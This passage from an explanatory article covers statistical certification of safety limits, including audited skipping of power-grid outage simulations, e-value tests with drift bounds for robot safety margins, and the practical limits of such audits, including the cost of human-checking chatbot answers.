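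The bound is slightly weaker for the outages that nobody simulates, since all the violations could be among them. If the audit covers 20% of the outages below the threshold, the limit for the rest is 15% / 0.8, or 18.75%. The 90% confidence also applies to each decision separately. With a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, an average of about 29 a day could exceed the limit without violating the guarantee. To be 90% confident in all 288 at once, the operator would need 50 clean audited outages per decision instead of 15.

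### Results and cost in simulations

The audited method stayed within its limit on all three networks. The table shows the share of simulations it still had to run for a single decision.

| Network | Limit of 15% | Limit of 5% | Limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 nodes | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| 300 nodes | 25% | 37% | 100% |
| 1,354 nodes | 47% | 53% | 76% |

At the 15% limit, at most 1.2% of the skipped outages were violations on any network. For the largest network, Manoharan reports the computation required as 47% in one place and 23% in another for what appears to be the same setting, so the saving there is uncertain.

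Strict limits require large audits. Manoharan's program chooses among eight audit sizes after seeing some of the results, so it has to use a stricter test. Under that test, certifying a 1% limit requires 437 audited outages without a violation, but the 300-node network has only about 268 outages to simulate.

On the largest network, Manoharan also compared the method with simpler ones:

| Method | Violations among skipped outages | Simulations run |
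|---|---|---|
| Skip whatever the formula predicts is safe | 33.5% | 1% |
| The same with a 10% safety margin | 33.6% | 1% |
| Threshold from past cases | 67.1% | 0% |
| Simulate the outages with the highest scores | 6.8% | 47% |
| Audited method | 1.1% | 47% |

Simulating the highest-scoring 47% also kept violations below 15%, but without an audit the operator would not have known that 47% was enough.

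A 90% guarantee can fail in up to 10% of trials, so Manoharan also counted the failures. With about 1,000 outages per decision, the violation rate exceeded 15% in 5.8% of 1,360 trials on the 118-node network and in no trials on the other two networks. The trials repeatedly split one pool of simulated cases, so they are good evidence that the sampling works but not that the method has been tested under every kind of grid condition.

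After the switch to the cost-minimising controller, 4.3% of the skipped outages were violations, compared with 16.6% under the old threshold. But the score had become less reliable, so the program had to run 84% of the simulations and most of the saving disappeared. The time that can be saved on these networks is also small. On the 300-node network, a full set of simulations takes about three seconds and the audited method takes about 0.8 seconds.

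### What the audit takes for granted

The guarantee assumes the simulation is correct. Anderson and colleagues warn that the standard simulation assumes the grid settles safely into its new state after a failure and generally does not follow a chain of further failures. Manoharan's certificate also covers only overloaded lines, not voltage problems.

Some simulations find no solution. Manoharan takes this as a sign that the outage has split the network and excludes such cases, which make up about 5% on the 300-node network. Control-room staff investigate them as possible voltage collapses. Counting them all as violations did not push the certificate over its limit on that network, but excluding them could matter on a grid close to collapse.

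The largest gap is that a grid can meet the limit on the violation rate and still be insecure. On the 1,354-node network, skipping 53% of about 1,750 outages leaves roughly 930 unsimulated. A 15% limit would permit 139 of these to be violations, while N−1 security permits none. The rate also counts every outage equally, although a line in the path of a storm is more likely to fail than others, and some failures would cut off power to far more people. Manoharan recommends always simulating the outages with the greatest impact and does not offer the method as a replacement for a full check where the rules require one.

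### Checking the evidence after every observation

An operator who audits every decision discards the evidence from earlier ones. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, keep certificates in use as long as conditions have not changed too much. They tested this on simulated robots with a safety filter, which predicts how close the robot will come to an obstacle and corrects its course, leaving a margin for prediction errors. The robot starts with a large margin that is known to be sufficient but makes it slow. As it drives, it records how often the prediction error exceeds each of several smaller margins, and it switches to one of them when there is enough evidence that errors rarely exceed it.

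The robot checks this evidence after every step, but an ordinary confidence interval is not valid under repeated checks. Suppose the error exceeds a margin exactly 10% of the time, and a tester wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%. If the tester checks once, after 29 observations, and certifies the margin only if there were no failures, the

 chance of wrongly certifying it is 4.7%. But a tester who does not pass may continue and check again after 46, 61 and 76 observations, allowing totals of one, two and three failures. Each check on its own has an error rate below 5%, but the chance of passing at least one of the four is about 10%. If the tester keeps collecting observations and checking indefinitely, that chance rises to 100%.

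E-values avoid this problem. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Here the hypothesis is that the failure rate is at least 10%. The bettor starts with $1, which grows by 5% after each success and shrinks by 45% after each failure. At a failure rate of exactly 10%, the average change is

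0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1,

so the bettor gains nothing on average, and at higher rates loses money. A result called Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) presents as the remedy for this kind of stopping, limits the chance that such a bettor's money *ever* reaches $20 to one in 20. The tester can therefore check after every observation and certify the margin as soon as the money reaches $20. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that e-values from different times can be multiplied without losing their validity, whereas p-values from ordinary tests lose theirs if earlier results decide when to stop.

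This freedom usually requires extra observations. The bettor needs 62 successes in a row to reach $20, compared with 29 for the single check. One failure raises the total to 75 observations. A bettor who staked everything each time could also reach $20 in 29, but the first failure would leave that bettor with nothing and end the test. Trakas and colleagues average several bets of different sizes so they don't have to guess the best one in advance.

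A tester could also use a graded measure of harm instead of counting successes and failures. Ramdas and Wang's book *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) includes a similar bet on the mean of any quantity between 0 and 1.

### Adding a bound on drift

A certificate from this test shows only that the risk was below 10% at some moment during the test, and the risk may have risen since. Trakas and colleagues therefore use a smaller margin only if

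certified risk + drift bound ≤ permitted risk.

The drift bound is the most the risk could have risen since any moment of the test. It has one term for changes in the robot's position and motion, another for changes in its steering commands, and a third for changes in the random disturbances that push it off course.

Suppose the permitted risk is 15%. The disturbances can raise the risk by at most 0.05 percentage points per step, and the other two terms together add one point. After 62 successes, the drift bound is 62 × 0.05 + 1 = 4.1 points. The total is 14.1%, so the robot can use the smaller margin. The total reaches 15% at step 80, and at step 81 the robot must return to the large margin unless a newer test has produced another certificate. New tests therefore start at regular intervals, with stricter thresholds that keep the combined chance of error within the original limit.

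If the disturbances could raise the risk ten times as fast, their term alone would reach 31 points by step 62, and the certificate would expire before the robot could use it. Similarly, when Trakas and colleagues raised the permitted speed of drift tenfold in simulation, the robot used almost exactly the large margin throughout.

In the main simulations, the new method kept the risk within the permitted 30% per step in all 200 runs at each of five settings. Two existing methods that control only the long-run average exceeded that limit at some point in 65.5% and 99.5% of runs through a maze. The best version of the new method also shortened the average trip from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds.

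To test whether the drift bound was necessary, Trakas and colleagues removed it. The risk then exceeded the limit in 5.5% to 20% of runs, compared with none under the full bound. However, the guarantee at that setting allows failures in up to 20% of runs, and halving the bound caused no failures. The bound used in these simulations was therefore quite cautious.

The method needs a drift bound that is known to be true. The simulated disturbances were designed to satisfy the bound, but a company with a real robot would have to justify it some other way. The 30% refers to breaking the filter's safety condition in one step, not to a collision. None of the robots using the full method hit anything, but the guarantee for a whole trip is much weaker. At the setting with the fastest trips, the theorem's bound on the chance of leaving the safe region reaches 100% within five steps (one second in the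 maze) after the first certificate becomes possible.

A drift bound suits conditions that change slowly and no faster than a known limit. The new grid controller raised the violation rate by 31 percentage points all at once, so a drift bound that covered the change would have been too large to be useful. For sudden changes like this, the operator needs a new audit.

### Where audits are impractical

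The grid is unusually easy to audit because simulating one outage takes about 12 milliseconds on the 300-node network and does no damage. Other systems may fail too rarely for an audit to help. Certifying a failure rate below one in 10,000 requires 30,000 cases without a failure, and a service that needs a new certificate every five minutes may not handle that many cases between certificates.

Some failures also appear only after a long delay, as interval cancers did in the Swedish screening trial. If harm takes 30 days to become visible and the failure rate can rise by 0.1 percentage points a day, the current rate could be up to three percentage points higher than even an audit of every case would show.

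Checking cases can also be impractical. If a chatbot company wanted 27 human-checked answers every five minutes, the number Manoharan's program needs for a 15% limit, it would have to check 7,776 answers a day. At three minutes each, that is full-time work for about 49 people on eight-hour days. A company running a robot or an agent that makes payments may only be able to find out whether an action is harmful by letting it happen. A simulator avoids the damage, but the company then has to assume that real failures are no more common than simulated ones.
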